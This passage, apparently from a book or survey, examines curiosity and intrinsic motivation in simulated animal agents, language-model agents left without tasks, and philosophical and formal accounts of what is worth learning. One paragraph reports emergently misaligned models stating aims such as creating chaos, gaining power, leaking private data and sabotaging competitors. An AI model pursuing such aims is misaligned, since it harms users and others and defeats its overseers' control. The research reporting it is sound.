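In all these environments, the agent's actions affect what it sees. In *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025) studied an agent whose actions have no such effect. They based their simulation on an experiment with real zebrafish larvae. The experimenters held each larva's head still and showed it moving stripes, which made it look as if the water was carrying the fish backwards. Swimming normally corrects this, but here it had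 no effect on the stripes. The larvae swam for a while, gave up, and later tried again.

The simulated fish has a body of six segments, five motors and a low-resolution camera. Keller and colleagues trained it with four standard intrinsic rewards: the 2017 prediction error, the error in predicting a random network's output, disagreement between three models, and learning progress. During training, all of these agents settled into either constant swimming or complete stillness, whereas the larvae keep switching between the two.

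Intrinsic reward clearly failed to sustain exploration here, but there was very little to explore. The stripes move in the same way whatever the fish does, so a good learner should soon have nothing left to learn about them. Keller and colleagues also reduced every agent's reward by an amount that grew with the square of the force it used. An agent with nothing left to learn should therefore keep still, so the agents that stopped may have been doing what their objective required. Constant swimming is harder to explain this way, unless the agent's own movements kept producing something it couldn't predict.

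The researchers' own method, 3M-Progress, does produce the switching. It uses two world models. The first comes from a fish that can swim freely, and the researchers freeze it before the main experiment. The second learns as the fish tries to swim with its head fixed. The mismatch is the squared difference between their predictions, and the reward is

reward = |recent average of the mismatch − current mismatch|

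Suppose the mismatch is 1 when the fish swims, because the frozen model predicts that swimming will move the stripes, and 0 when it rests. After a long swim, the recent average is close to 1, so further swimming earns almost nothing. Resting then earns nearly 1 at first, and less as the average falls. Once the average nears 0, swimming earns nearly 1 again. Because the agent can keep collecting this reward long after its second model has stopped improving, it is being rewarded for switching between swimming and resting rather than for learning.

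The agent's behavior also depended heavily on the built-in knowledge. To create the frozen model, Keller and colleagues trained a free-swimming fish to reach a point in front of it for an ordinary reward. The episodes were long enough for the fish to rest after arriving, so the model included experience of both swimming and resting. They used the model only to calculate the curiosity reward, not to plan.

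With this reward, the agent began to switch reliably within 10 million steps. Keller and colleagues also matched each recorded cell in the larvae's brains with the most similar unit in the agent's networks. The match accounted for nearly all the variation that a model could be expected to explain, and was far better than the match for agents trained with the other intrinsic rewards.

But a resemblance to a fish's brain is not evidence of purpose. An observer who knows the formula can predict that the agent will alternate, but only because the formula nearly specifies that behaviour, and Shah wanted to exclude goals of this kind. The researchers also tested the agent in the same conditions it trained in. A more informative test would be to free its head, so that swimming moved the stripes again, and check whether it still alternated.

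### Flies that turn left and right

*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) modelled fruit flies, gave its agents more choices and tested them somewhere new. The agents control a detailed simulation of a fly's body, and every tenth of a second they choose one of seven actions: forward, left, hard left, right, hard right, stop or groom. Lower-level programs carry out the chosen action, using steps and grooming recorded from real flies. The agents can therefore walk and groom from the start, and only have to learn when to choose each action.

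The researchers trained agents on 20 intrinsic rewards, each for 50 million decisions, in arenas with obstacles and sources of odour. They then stopped the training and placed each agent, a simulated fly, on a ball in the dark, with its head fixed and nothing to smell. This setup matched an earlier experiment in which nine real flies walked on a ball for 30 minutes each. In the real flies, activity in one part of the brain weakly predicted which way the fly would turn 8 to 15 seconds later.

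For nine of the 20 rewards, the agent never turned or turned in only one direction. This is another case where behaviour collapsed into a single habit, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the agents could no longer learn and had lost the sights and smells they had used in training. A policy that circles to the left without those cues may have explored its training arena well.

The best overall match to the real flies was Diversity Is All You Need, or DIAYN, a skill-discovery method from the competence family. At the start of an episode, the agent receives a randomly chosen label, called a skill. A second network estimates the label from what the agent senses. At each step the agent earns

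reward = log q(skill | what it senses) − log π(action | what it senses, skill)

Here q is the probability the second network assigns to the correct skill, and π is the probability with which the agent chose its action. The first term rewards the agent for behaving in a way that reveals the skill. The second rewards it for choosing unlikely actions, which keeps its actions partly random.

| Accuracy in predicting the next turn (50% is chance) | From brain or network activity | From movement alone |
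|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% |

In the flies, brain activity predicted turns about 1.1 times as accurately as movement alone. The ratio for DIAYN was the same, although its turns were easier to predict. When turns were predicted from network activity, Never Give Up, a curiosity method, came closest to the flies' accuracy, but its network activity predicted turns no better than its movements did. Some flies favour left turns and others right, and DIAYN reproduced these differences too. Each of its nine runs used a different skill, and the skills varied widely in their turning bias. The bias varied much less in an untrained DIAYN network on the same schedule, so most of the variety came from training.

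Untrained networks and one of the entropy methods matched the flies' average turning bias. Choosing at random among movements copied from flies was enough to produce a realistic average. This is a second version of the environment-design explanation, in which the structure comes from the body that the researchers built.

DIAYN partly meets the test of purpose. Its objective predicts that different skills will lead to recognisably different behaviour, and they still did so on a ball in the dark, where it had never trained. Its behaviour is random in two senses that are easy to confuse. The agent picks its skill at random, as the woman with the manhole covers may have picked her subject, and its individual movements are partly random, but it follows the same skill for the whole run. However, DIAYN is not rewarded for learning how the world works. The agent is given the skill's label at the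 start, and its reward depends on how easily another network can identify that label.

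## What do language-model agents do when nobody gives them a task?

The simulated flies needed 50 million decisions of training on intrinsic reward before their tests. An agent built on a language model can act in a new world without such training, because it has already learned from human writing what people do with their time. A language model is a program trained first to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, and then to follow instructions and complete tasks. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools and feeds the results of its actions back to it.

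Developers train language-model agents to predict text and to do what people ask, and no formula scores each observation by how much the agent learns from it. If one of these agents behaves purposefully without a task, that doesn't mean an agent whose only objective is learning would do the same. But these agents can show what earlier training supplies when nobody gives them a goal.

### Thirteen agents on an island

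Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, put thirteen copies of the coding assistant Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island for thirty hours each. The island has platforms of different heights, the tallest called the Spire, and twelve cubes, a rock and a ring that an agent can carry. An agent can also walk, jump, stop, and place or throw what it is holding. It receives a text list of every object's position, shape and colour, but no images. The island has no score and no way to win.

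Each session opened with the single word "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, an automatic message asked it to keep doing whatever it wanted. Once an hour, the researchers' software cleared the conversation and restored the island to its starting state. Only the agent's own files survived, with one recording events and another recording knowledge and techniques. The researchers added the hourly resets because agents without them became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, so the agents stayed busy partly because of the set-up.

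The agents also read a file that described them as naturally curious and easily bored, with a love of exploring and learning new things and a hatred of acting blindly. The file did not name any specific activity.

### What the agents did

They climbed, stacked cubes into towers, and laid out letters, spirals and star patterns on the ground. One set the ring on a ledge and threw blocks at it as in basketball, then arranged ten blocks as bowling pins and threw the rock at them. Another surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to hop all the way around it without touching the ground.

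All thirteen agents started with the same island and the same files, but their histories soon diverged. Eight reached the top of the Spire, one in hour 2 and another in hour 30. Four built a column of at least ten blocks. Agent 12 drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. It started each session by checking its list of earlier figures and choosing one that was missing. Like the manhole covers, this is an arbitrary subject pursued methodically. The divergence probably began by chance, since language models usually pick their words partly at random, and the agents' notes then carried early differences from one hour to the next.

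Some agents also stopped acting for a while. In hour 17, one built a spiral galaxy out of blocks, wrote that it was resting on the galaxy's edge, and answered each of the next few automatic messages with a single full stop. Cloos and colleagues label such periods "resting" because the agents often described them as deliberate breaks. But a model with nothing more to do might also answer repeated automatic messages with full stops.

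Some of the behaviour is what we would expect from an agent trying to learn. Agent 1 had measured that a block thrown straight up from the ground reached a height of 19.55. When it threw one while jumping, it expected about 26 and measured 32.24. It suspected that the block had inherited some of its upward speed. A throw made while falling could test this. If the extra height came only from releasing the block higher up, the block should still go higher than one thrown from the ground, but if it inherited the agent's speed, it might not go as high. The agent tried it and measured 16.27. It had chosen an action for which its hypotheses predicted different results, as a planner seeking information gain would.

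The researchers chose this episode as emblematic, but six of the thirteen agents made the same discovery and tested it. The researchers hadn't known that the simulator allowed it. Another AI model had added the rule without being asked while writing the island's code.

Agent 10 corrected its own mistake. It believed it had juggled two blocks for fifty cycles, then noticed that this had taken 2.4 seconds, less than the 2.6 seconds a single throw takes to go up and come down. It worked out that it had been grabbing the blocks again just after letting go. It withdrew the record, waited longer between catches, and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

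Learning about the island would explain the throwing experiments, but it is a poor explanation for much of the rest. Agent 9 spent most of its last fifteen hours arranging the same twelve cubes into patterns, including a hexagram, Orion and the Big Dipper. By then it knew how to place a cube, so a new constellation could teach it very little about the island. It also built a sundial, although the listing it received contained no light or shadow.

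### What they learned

Cloos and colleagues tested whether the thirty hours had taught the agents anything by giving each of the thirteen a goal and one hour on a new island. They compared the results with those of thirteen agents that had the same model but empty memory files.

| Goal | After 30 hours | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Objects placed on the Spire, on average | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Agents that built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
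| Most five-block towers built by one agent | 16 | 6 |
| Agents that failed to throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 | more than half |
| Tallest single tower | similar | similar |

The experienced agents had not prepared for any of these goals. Their advantage must come from their files, because the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed the same. But they were compared only with agents that had no experience, so the result doesn't show whether self-chosen activity teaches more than thirty hours of random moves or of practice on set tasks.

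The researchers then edited the files of three agents and ran each version five times on every goal. The island starts with twelve cubes, enough for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard enough produces more. When the researchers erased every mention of this from agent 2's files, its average fell from six towers to two, and its results on the other goals didn't change. When they erased agent 1's notes on throwing while jumping, the agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. It also got more objects onto the Spire than before, probably because it went back to carrying them up and placing them, which was slower but more reliable.

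Researchers can remove a false belief in the same way. Agent 7 had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It was one of the weakest tower builders in the group, but it built significantly taller towers after the researchers deleted the claim. Two of the experienced agents had stacked only four blocks in the tallest-tower test, fewer than any agent without experience.

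Agent 12 shows how long such a belief can last. Early on, it concluded that a jump raised it by about two centimetres and recorded this as verified. Agent 1 measured a rise of more than six metres. Agent 12 added a note that climbing was a dead end and not worth any time. It never stood on a raised platform during its thirty hours or in the tests afterwards.

An agent that planned for information gain would have given up this belief sooner, unless it was certain. Another jump takes almost no effort, and if the belief is wrong, the agent can reach most of the island's height. Agent 12 instead treated a sentence in its notes as settled, much as an agent with a dogmatic prior keeps to its routine, though Agent 12 did so without a threat. The belief may also help explain why it drew 25 figures on the ground, which it could do without climbing.

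### An instruction to be curious

In the main experiment, the agent read in a file every hour that it loves exploring and gets bored easily. That is close to being given a task, so at least part of its purpose could have come from the researchers. An agent described as easily bored might well draw a different figure each hour. But the file didn't mention towers, bowling or stars, so those particular activities came from somewhere else.

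To test the file's influence, Cloos and colleagues ran five more Claude agents without it for thirty hours each. They also cut their other instructions to a short note on where the agent's files were and how to look up the island's commands. They found no clear difference in the range of activities that the agents recorded. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently builds, climbs and draws even when it isn't described as curious.

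The agents in these runs still had other sources of direction. They kept receiving automatic messages not to stop, and their knowledge file still contained its original guidance to mark uncertain claims as hypotheses and note what would confirm or refute them. For a model trained to follow instructions, that guidance is close to a request to run experiments. The comparison also involved only five agents. It was based on which kinds of activity they recorded, so it could miss a change in how long they kept at each one or how thoroughly they tested their ideas.

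Cloos and colleagues also kept the character file the same and changed the model, giving the full instructions to five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Both groups took up a much narrower range of activities than the Claude agents. Only one GPT agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded laying out a pattern on the ground. The GPT agents also spent more time resting or editing their files than the Claude agents did. A language model that searched the records for signs of play found about 38 episodes per Claude agent, 22 per Kimi agent and 15 per GPT agent.

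Other models did not show the full variety of activities even with the file, and Claude showed a similar variety without it. This suggests that most of the activities came from the model's training, while the instructions and automatic messages supplied some of the pressure to keep doing something. But we can't attribute the whole difference between models to training, because each ran inside its own company's coding assistant, which added its own default instructions.

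An agent may investigate even a one-word instruction. One GPT agent was told "Begin" and took the word as a possible clue to how the world worked. It said the word in the island's chat, and nothing happened. Over the next few hours, it walked to the places where objects first appear and climbed one platform after another, saying "Begin" at each and watching for an effect. Later it tried again while holding the ring, and then while holding a block. The agent was systematically testing a hypothesis that it would never have had if the researchers had opened with another word.

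### Six models with a memory and an operator

Unlike the island, the setup in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) had no objects to play with. Agents could only store and search notes and send messages to a human operator, who could reply but couldn't start a conversation. Szeider ran six models (two from Anthropic, two from OpenAI, and one each from xAI and Google) three times each. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's closing message in each cycle became a note to itself in the next.

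The instructions said the agent had no external task and could do what it wanted. But they also described it as designed for continuous exploration and told it to choose what to explore, so they too hinted at a purpose.

Szeider sorts the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. One agent running OpenAI's o3 started from ant colonies and proposed a "negative pheromone" to mark routes to avoid. It turned the idea into an algorithm, analysed a small case mathematically and wrote a program to test it. It could not run the program, so it traced the steps by reasoning and found four bugs. In four runs, the agent studied its own behaviour. One running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its notes. It then replaced the prediction with a less specific one.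 In the other seven runs, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature.

The pattern depended heavily on the model. Agents pursued projects in all six runs with OpenAI's models and philosophy in all three with Claude Opus 4.1. Szeider concludes that the models show characteristic behavior "rather than random exploration", and considers training on human text the most plausible explanation.

The consistency is less striking than it sounds, because Szeider set the models to choose their most likely next word nearly every time, which makes repeated runs more alike. But this can't fully explain it, since xAI's Grok 4 produced each pattern once on the most predictable setting. The surroundings also favoured introspection, because the agents had nothing to examine except their notes, their own output and one human correspondent. The operator's answers may also have mattered. When the Gemini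 agent asked about its purpose, the operator said it was there to explore without guidance, so that others could see what emerged.

These agents also had very little to learn from. Apart from the operator's answers, the o3 agent received no new evidence about ants or algorithms, so an ideal Bayesian learner in its place would have gained almost no information about them. A limited reasoner can still learn by working out consequences of what it already knows, as the agent did when it found the bugs. This kind of learning fits Schmidhuber's idea of progress better than it fits information gain.

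### A small model that sets its own tasks

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) used a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and made choosing a task an explicit step. On each run, the agent proposed a task, wrote and ran code to carry it out, and could save notes for later runs. Its instructions encouraged it to be curious, explore the files around it and write down what it had done.

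The agent solved its own tasks well but chose them poorly. Over repeated runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker, and several programs to detect perfect numbers and squares. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such exercises are common in the model's training data. The agent never looked at the files around it unless it was encouraged to explore, and then it often got stuck rereading the same ones.

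The agent repeated some tasks because its memory was incomplete. If it didn't record a finished task, or saved the result without the task itself, it was likely to propose the same task on the next run. It chose the most varied tasks when it was asked to store the task, the action and the outcome together. A user could also steer it towards more novel tasks, but only briefly, because it didn't save the advice.

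Nachkov and colleagues report informal observations, without counts. They suggest that the weakness comes from training, since the model has probably never practised inventing tasks, and that researchers could train an agent to choose better ones. The model, the instructions and the surroundings all differed from those on the island, so we can't tell which difference explains the duller results. The model's ability probably matters. On the island, agents running Anthropic's smaller models Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 also showed signs of play, but over the first ten hours Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku on each sign.

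Changkun's account of coding agents without goals is similar, but it is only an anecdote from a blog. Every time he restarted the experiment, Claude built Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, and OpenAI's Codex built a to-do list. He describes these choices as samples from each model's prior, which here means what the model tends to produce, not beliefs about the world as in the Bayesian sense.

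Training may also shape what a model says its aims are. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) lists misaligned models' answers to questions about what they would do with complete freedom. Models in a group labelled "trivia" named aims such as creating chaos and gaining personal power, and one in the "code" group mentioned leaking private information and sabotaging competitors. The questions were leading, and a model might do something quite different if left alone.

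### Self-set purposes or human pastimes?

The agents may be re-enacting what people do. Human writing includes many stories about curious people with free time, and a model that reads about a curious being on an island can continue the story. This would explain why so many of the activities have human names, and why an agent would build a sundial where it cannot observe any shadows. It also fits the palindrome checkers and the to-do lists.

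The other reading is that the agents set their own purposes. Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples can't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because the agents learned things in an unfamiliar world that helped them later. This rules out simple replay, but the agents may still have been re-enacting a known pastime in a new place, which also requires learning. For example, someone who goes bowling with driftwood on an unfamiliar beach has to learn how driftwood falls.

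The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because a goal can come from someone else and still guide what an agent does. Several of the island agents pursued their goals in a way that meets Shah's test. Agent 9 wanted to wear the ring, but the island's rules didn't let it place the ring where it was standing. So it put the ring where agents reappear after falling off the island, walked off the edge, and reappeared inside the ring. An observer who knew the goal could have predicted that the agent would look for another method, though few human stories would have suggested the one it found.

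It is still unclear whether these agents also have a more general purpose that guides which pastimes they choose. Curiosity about the island is an obvious candidate, but it doesn't explain the constellations well.

An experiment could test whether an agent is re-enacting human pastimes or trying to learn by making the familiar pastime uninformative. Suppose one beach of an island has ten pins and a ball, and the agent's notes already describe accurately how they behave. The other beach has nameless grey lumps that follow an undiscovered rule, such as rising into the air when two of them touch. An agent that re-enacts human pastimes should go bowling, while one whose purpose is to learn should go to the lumps and leave once it understands them. The experimenters could then apply the lumps' rule to the pins, let the agent see one pin behave oddly, and check whether it changes beaches.

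That would test for a purpose of learning, but an agent might invent other purposes. Researchers could test how much this depends on human examples by training two models on the same text, except that one version leaves out bowling, skittles and every other game of knocking things down. If agents running the second model still invented such a game, or another of similar complexity, they would not need the human example. If they invented no such game, the purpose probably came from the example. The experiment would be expensive because both models would have to be capable enough to invent games.

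The agents in either experiment should have no character file, no advice about hypotheses and no messages telling them to continue. They should also have a command that ends the run permanently, because agents in the island study could rest but not leave. If most agents used the command within minutes, that would show that much of the purposeful behavior the researchers observed came from the automatic messages.

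## Does a learner need another goal to say what is worth learning?

The agents on the simulated island began each session with the single word "Begin". The philosopher Karl Popper gave an equally bare instruction to a group of physics students at a lecture in Vienna in the late 1920s. He told them to take pencil and paper, observe carefully and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. Popper (1957) uses the story in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* to argue that observation always needs "a chosen object, a definite task, an interest, a point of view, a problem". He also tells of a man who spent his life writing down everything he could observe and left the results to the Royal Society as evidence. Popper thinks it isn't useful to collect observations in the way that it can be useful to collect beetles.

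Telling an agent to learn seems no more helpful than telling it to observe, because neither instruction specifies what to learn or observe. If somebody also has to tell a learner what to learn, an agent whose only objective is learning would need a second goal to get started.

### What a learner needs before it observes

Popper argues that no two experiences are exactly alike, so an observer can notice a repetition only if it already treats some things as the same. He gives the example of puppies that sniffed a lighted cigarette once and refused to go near it again. A few days later, they ran away sneezing from a rolled piece of white paper. The paper was a repetition of the cigarette only because the puppies responded to it as one. Similarly, a hungry animal divides its surroundings into things it can eat and things it can't, while a fleeing animal looks for hiding places.

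Expectations therefore have to come before observations. Earlier observations may have produced those expectations, but those observations depended on still earlier expectations. Popper thinks the chain ends in expectations an organism is born with. These can be wrong. For example, a newborn baby "expects" to be fed, but its parents may abandon it.

He applies the argument to a machine that learns the laws of a very simple world, such as a sequence of coloured counters. He has no doubt that somebody could build one. But its makers would have to give it a model class by deciding beforehand which counters count as the same colour and what kinds of law the machine can discover.

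Popper is right that a learner needs something before it observes. A knowledge-seeking agent's prior and model class meet that need, but they are not a second goal. The robot in front of eight closed rooms has a problem because it doesn't know the colours of the balls, and it needn't have any use for the answer. Popper thinks one of our most important inborn expectations is that we will find regularities, and he connects it with a need to find them. That need, which children take pleasure in satisfying, is already close to a desire to learn.

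So the argument rules out a learner with no starting beliefs, but an agent with a prior can respond sensibly to the word "observe" by looking wherever it expects to learn most. The students could have done the same. They probably asked because they assumed Popper had something particular in mind.

### Phone books and grains of sand

A prior gives an agent questions to ask, but some of them may not be worth answering. Sosa (2001), in *For the love of truth*, imagines sitting in a dentist's waiting room with only a telephone book within reach. If rational people wanted truth as such, they would have to read it or miss an easy chance to get something they wanted. The same goes for the vast number of facts about how far apart the grains of sand are in a cubic foot of the Sahara. Sosa concludes that it is absurd, or at best problematic, to think that we want truth as such. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic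 Goals and Epistemic Values*, likewise asks whether somebody who declines to spend an evening memorising the phone book for Topeka, Kansas, has missed an opportunity.

Dennis Whitcomb writes that it is better to know deep truths about physics than the number of grains of sand on the nearest beach. Some philosophers argue from such comparisons that inquiry must aim at something besides truth, such as importance, because if truth were its only aim, one truth would be as good as another.

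Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, finds a gap in this argument. The comparison works only if the two truths contain the same amount of truth, and nobody has shown that they do. Learning that a man has two children, a girl and a boy, is better than learning only about the girl, but only because there is more to learn. The difference isn't always so clear from the grammar. A sentence about the distance between two grains might express one truth, or three (x is a grain, y is a grain, and they are a certain distance apart), or five if we also count the existence of each grain. Bertrand Russell thought that "Socrates is dead" combined two statements, that Socrates was alive and that he is not alive now. Treanor compares counting truths by the sentence to measuring whisky by the mouthful, but says sentences vary far more than mouthfuls.

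Treanor argues that anyone who uses the sand example needs a proper measure of how much truth a sentence contains, and that nobody has supplied one. He doesn't claim that trivial truths contain less truth than important ones.

Bits are such a measure, at least for an agent with a given prior, and they support Treanor's complaint about counting sentences. A thousand grains of sand have 499,500 distances between pairs, but about 3,000 numbers, three coordinates for each grain, determine them all. Once an agent knows the coordinates, any further sentence about a distance adds zero bits, so the Sahara contains much less to learn than the number of sentences suggests.

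However, counting bits does not show that physics is generally more worth learning than the positions of grains of sand. Two grains in a cubic foot of sand are at most 528 millimetres apart, so learning the distance between them to the nearest millimetre can give an agent up to about 9 bits. If the agent considers it equally likely that stars do or don't form when clouds of gas collapse, learning the answer gives it 1 bit. If it instead has 500 equally likely theories of star formation, learning which is right gives it about 9 bits, as much as the sand. Which subject gives more bits depends on the agent's prior. In the waiting room, a pure learner that considers all seven-digit numbers equally likely expects about 23 bits from each entry in the phone book, so it would probably start reading.

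A defender of physics could reply that a theory of star formation applies to billions of stars, while the distance between two grains applies only to those grains. Measuring information in bits doesn't capture this advantage. Suppose an agent can look at one lamp in either of two rooms, each with a thousand lamps. The agent knows that in the first room a single switch turns all the lamps red or all of them green, with even odds. In the second, each lamp is independently red or green, also with even odds. One look tells the agent the colour of all thousand lamps in the first room, but of only one lamp in the second. The agent gains 1 bit either way, because it already knew that the lamps in the first room would match.

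A different measure of learning does favour the general truth. We can calculate the agent's uncertainty about each lamp separately and add up the results, instead of calculating its uncertainty about the whole room. This sum falls by 1,000 bits after the agent looks in the room with the switch, and by 1 bit after it looks in the other. An agent that wants to predict as many separate things as possible therefore has a reason to prefer laws to isolated facts, even if it has no other use for the laws.

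But somebody has to decide which predictions belong on the list. If the list includes all 499,500 distances between the thousand grains of sand, the agent has a strong reason to measure them. Once there is a list, the idea of learning can give a reason to prefer general truths to isolated ones, but it doesn't determine whether the list should be about lamps, stars or sand.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher would let human interests decide what is worth learning. He compares science to mapmaking, because maps show what matters to the societies that make them. Scientists have a potentially endless number of things to study, and they take up issues that are, in his words, "significant for people at a particular stage in the evolution of human culture" (quoted in the Carnegie Council's review of *Science, Truth, and Democracy*). An agent whose only goal is to gain bits of information has no such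 interests, but its designers can build their own interests into its starting beliefs, as in the case of the designer who wanted a robot to study the seabed.

Pritchard, in *Truth as a Fundamental Value*, takes a position between these two. He argues that truth can be a fundamental value even if trivial truths are less valuable than others. A person may be able to hold that view, but an agent that maximises information gain can't act on it, because its formula scores one bit of information about sand the same as one bit about stars.

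If Kitcher is right, what a pure learner studies is arbitrary unless its designers' interests have shaped its beliefs. But its actions needn't be random, just as someone who arbitrarily chooses to collect manhole covers can still collect them carefully. Kitcher's view also doesn't show that every learner needs a practical goal, because people's interests include curiosity.

### People who click on shock pens

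People are often curious about things that don't matter. In *Natural curiosity*, Nagel (2023) describes an experiment by Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan, who left people in a room for four minutes, supposedly to wait for another study. A box held thirty pens that people could click to pass the time. The research assistant explained that the ten pens with red stickers would always give a painful shock and the ten with green stickers never would. The ten with yellow stickers were a mixture.

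| Sticker | What people expected | Average number of clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Perhaps a shock | 4.16 |
| Green | No shock | 1.69 |
| Red | A shock | 1.03 |

People clicked the yellow pens more than the red and green ones combined, though they had nothing practical to gain and could get a shock. If they had only wanted variety, they could have alternated between red and green.

An agent that believed the assistant and chose clicks only for the information they yielded would make a similar choice. If half the yellow pens give shocks, clicking one for the first time yields about 1 bit, and clicking a red or green pen yields none. The agent would click each yellow pen once and then stop. People were less systematic. They also clicked pens whose effect they already knew, and their number of yellow clicks varied widely (SD = 3.67). They may have clicked some red and green pens to check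 whether the assistant was telling the truth.

Nagel cites other research in which people or animals make sacrifices or take risks for knowledge they can't use. Rhesus monkeys gave up juice to learn the results of gambles, even though they could do nothing with the information. They gave up the most when the odds were close to even, which is when a result carries the most information. People accepted a risk of electric shock to hear the answer to a trivia question or find out how a magic trick worked, and they accepted a larger risk when they were more curious.

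People aren't always most curious where they have the most information to gain, though. They say they are most curious about trivia questions when they are moderately confident of their answer, and less curious when they have no idea. Learning the answer gives about 1 bit to someone hesitating between two possible answers and 7.6 bits to someone hesitating between two hundred, so a learner that sought the most bits would be more curious about the question it knew nothing about. Nagel's explanation is that curiosity favours challenges a learner can manage.

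Peter Carruthers, whose theory Nagel discusses, thinks that curiosity still depends on a person's wider interests. For example, a park visitor who likes wildlife goes over to look at an unfamiliar animal in a tree, while someone without that interest walks on. Nagel doubts that this explains why people clicked the pens, since they were presumably not pen enthusiasts. Octopuses also pass plastic toys from arm to arm and tow them across the water, and it is hard to name a long-standing interest that this serves.

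The pen experiment is therefore evidence against the claim that a learner needs another goal to choose a question. It is weaker evidence about pure learners in general, because people's sense of what is interesting evolved, possibly to aid survival.

### How much an observation is worth

An agent with a goal can put a price on a question. The value of information is how much better the agent expects to do if it can make an observation before it decides:

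value of information = expected payoff of the best decision after the observation − expected payoff of the best decision without it

Suppose a prize worth 10 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and the agent may open only one. Without further information, it expects 5 from either door. If it can first observe which door hides the prize, it will get 10, so the observation is worth 5. Somebody has also tossed a fair coin and covered it with a cup. Lifting the cup reveals how the coin landed, but nothing depends on the result, so this observation is worth 0.

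Each observation carries 1 bit, because each settles a question with two equally likely answers. Without the goal, a learner that can make only one observation has no reason to prefer the prize to the coin. If a six-sided die is under the cup instead, the pure learner should lift the cup, since seeing the die gives 2.6 bits.

Even evidence about the prize can be worthless. Suppose the agent can buy a hint that names the correct door three times out of four.

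| Observation | Expected information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Which door hides the prize | 1 bit | 5 |
| How the coin landed | 1 bit | 0 |
| A hint, at even odds | 0.19 bits | 2.5 |
| A hint, when the agent is already 80% sure of the left door | 0.12 bits | 0 |

In the last row, a hint favouring the right door lowers the agent's confidence in the left door from 80 to 57 per cent. The agent still opens the left door, so it would have done as well without the hint. Information has value to this agent only if it might change what the agent does.

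Two such hints can be valuable together even if each is worth nothing alone. If the hints are independent and both favour the right-hand door, the agent becomes 69 per cent sure of that door and switches to it. Averaged over all possible hints, the pair is worth 0.625. An agent that considers one hint at a time would never seek the first, just as a one-step maximiser would never enter the corridor. So a goal doesn't remove the need to plan ahead, and may increase it, because expected information gains add up across observations while the values of observations don't.

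In his 1967 paper *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never has negative value for an agent that follows Bayes' rule and maximises its expected payoff. After any observation, the agent can still take the action it would have taken without looking, and it changes its action only if it expects another to be better. So its best decision after looking is at least as good, on average, as its best decision without looking. The two are equally good if the same action is best whatever the agent sees.

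The proof assumes that looking costs nothing and doesn't change the payoffs. If somebody moves the prize whenever the agent looks, the agent may do better not to look. If looking has a price, the agent should pay up to 5 to learn about the doors and nothing to learn about the coin.

When an observation has no value to an agent, Good's theorem implies only that the agent has no reason to avoid it, so the theorem doesn't give every agent a reason to learn everything. A treasure hunter could lift the cup or leave it alone, but a pure learner has a reason to lift it and would walk across the room to do so if there were nothing better to learn in that time.

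### Preparing for a goal that nobody has named yet

An agent may also know that it will be given a goal but not which one. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) studied this case in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. The agent first explores without any reward. Someone then gives it a reward function, which assigns points to each action in each state, and the agent has to work out a good policy from the data already collected. The data have to be good enough to do this for every possible reward function.

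Jin and colleagues' method gives the agent temporary goals. For each state at each time step, the agent pretends that arriving there earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, and learns how to get there with an ordinary reward-seeking algorithm. It ignores states that no policy can reach often, because they can hardly affect the result for any goal. It then repeatedly picks one of the learned policies at random, follows it, and records what happens. Each policy is an organised attempt to reach a particular state, even though the agent picks among them at random.

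The number of episodes the method needs is at most about

H⁵ × S² × A ÷ ε²

Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, H is the number of steps in an episode, and ε is how far the final policy's total reward may fall short of the best possible. The formula leaves out constants, logarithms, and a term that matters less as ε gets smaller. Jin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no method can manage with fewer than about

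H² × S² × A ÷ ε²

The bounds have different powers of H, but both scale with S². An agent that knows its reward function from the start needs a number of episodes proportional to S, so in the worst case, being ready for any goal multiplies the episodes needed by a factor of S. With 100 states, that means roughly a hundred times as much exploration.

A single action shows where the factor comes from. Suppose a door leads at random to one of 100 rooms, and the agent wants to know what going through it is worth, to within 0.1. If it knows that each room gives a fixed reward between 0 and 1, it only has to estimate an average. Errors in the estimated frequencies of different rooms partly cancel, and about 1 ÷ 0.1², or 100, trips are enough. But if somebody chooses the rewards after seeing the agent's estimates, they could set the reward to 1 in exactly those rooms whose frequency the agent has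 overestimated and to 0 in the others. The errors then add up instead of cancelling. After n trips their total is roughly √(100 ÷ n), so the agent needs about 10,000 trips to bring it down to 0.1.

This is the worst case, and a goal that somebody chose without regard to the agent's mistakes would usually be less demanding. If the agent has a list of N possible goals before it starts, the extra factor for this door is roughly the logarithm of N, which is about 3 for twenty goals. A vague idea of what the knowledge is for can therefore avoid most of the extra exploration. The factor disappears in a world without chance, where one trip is enough to learn where a door leads.

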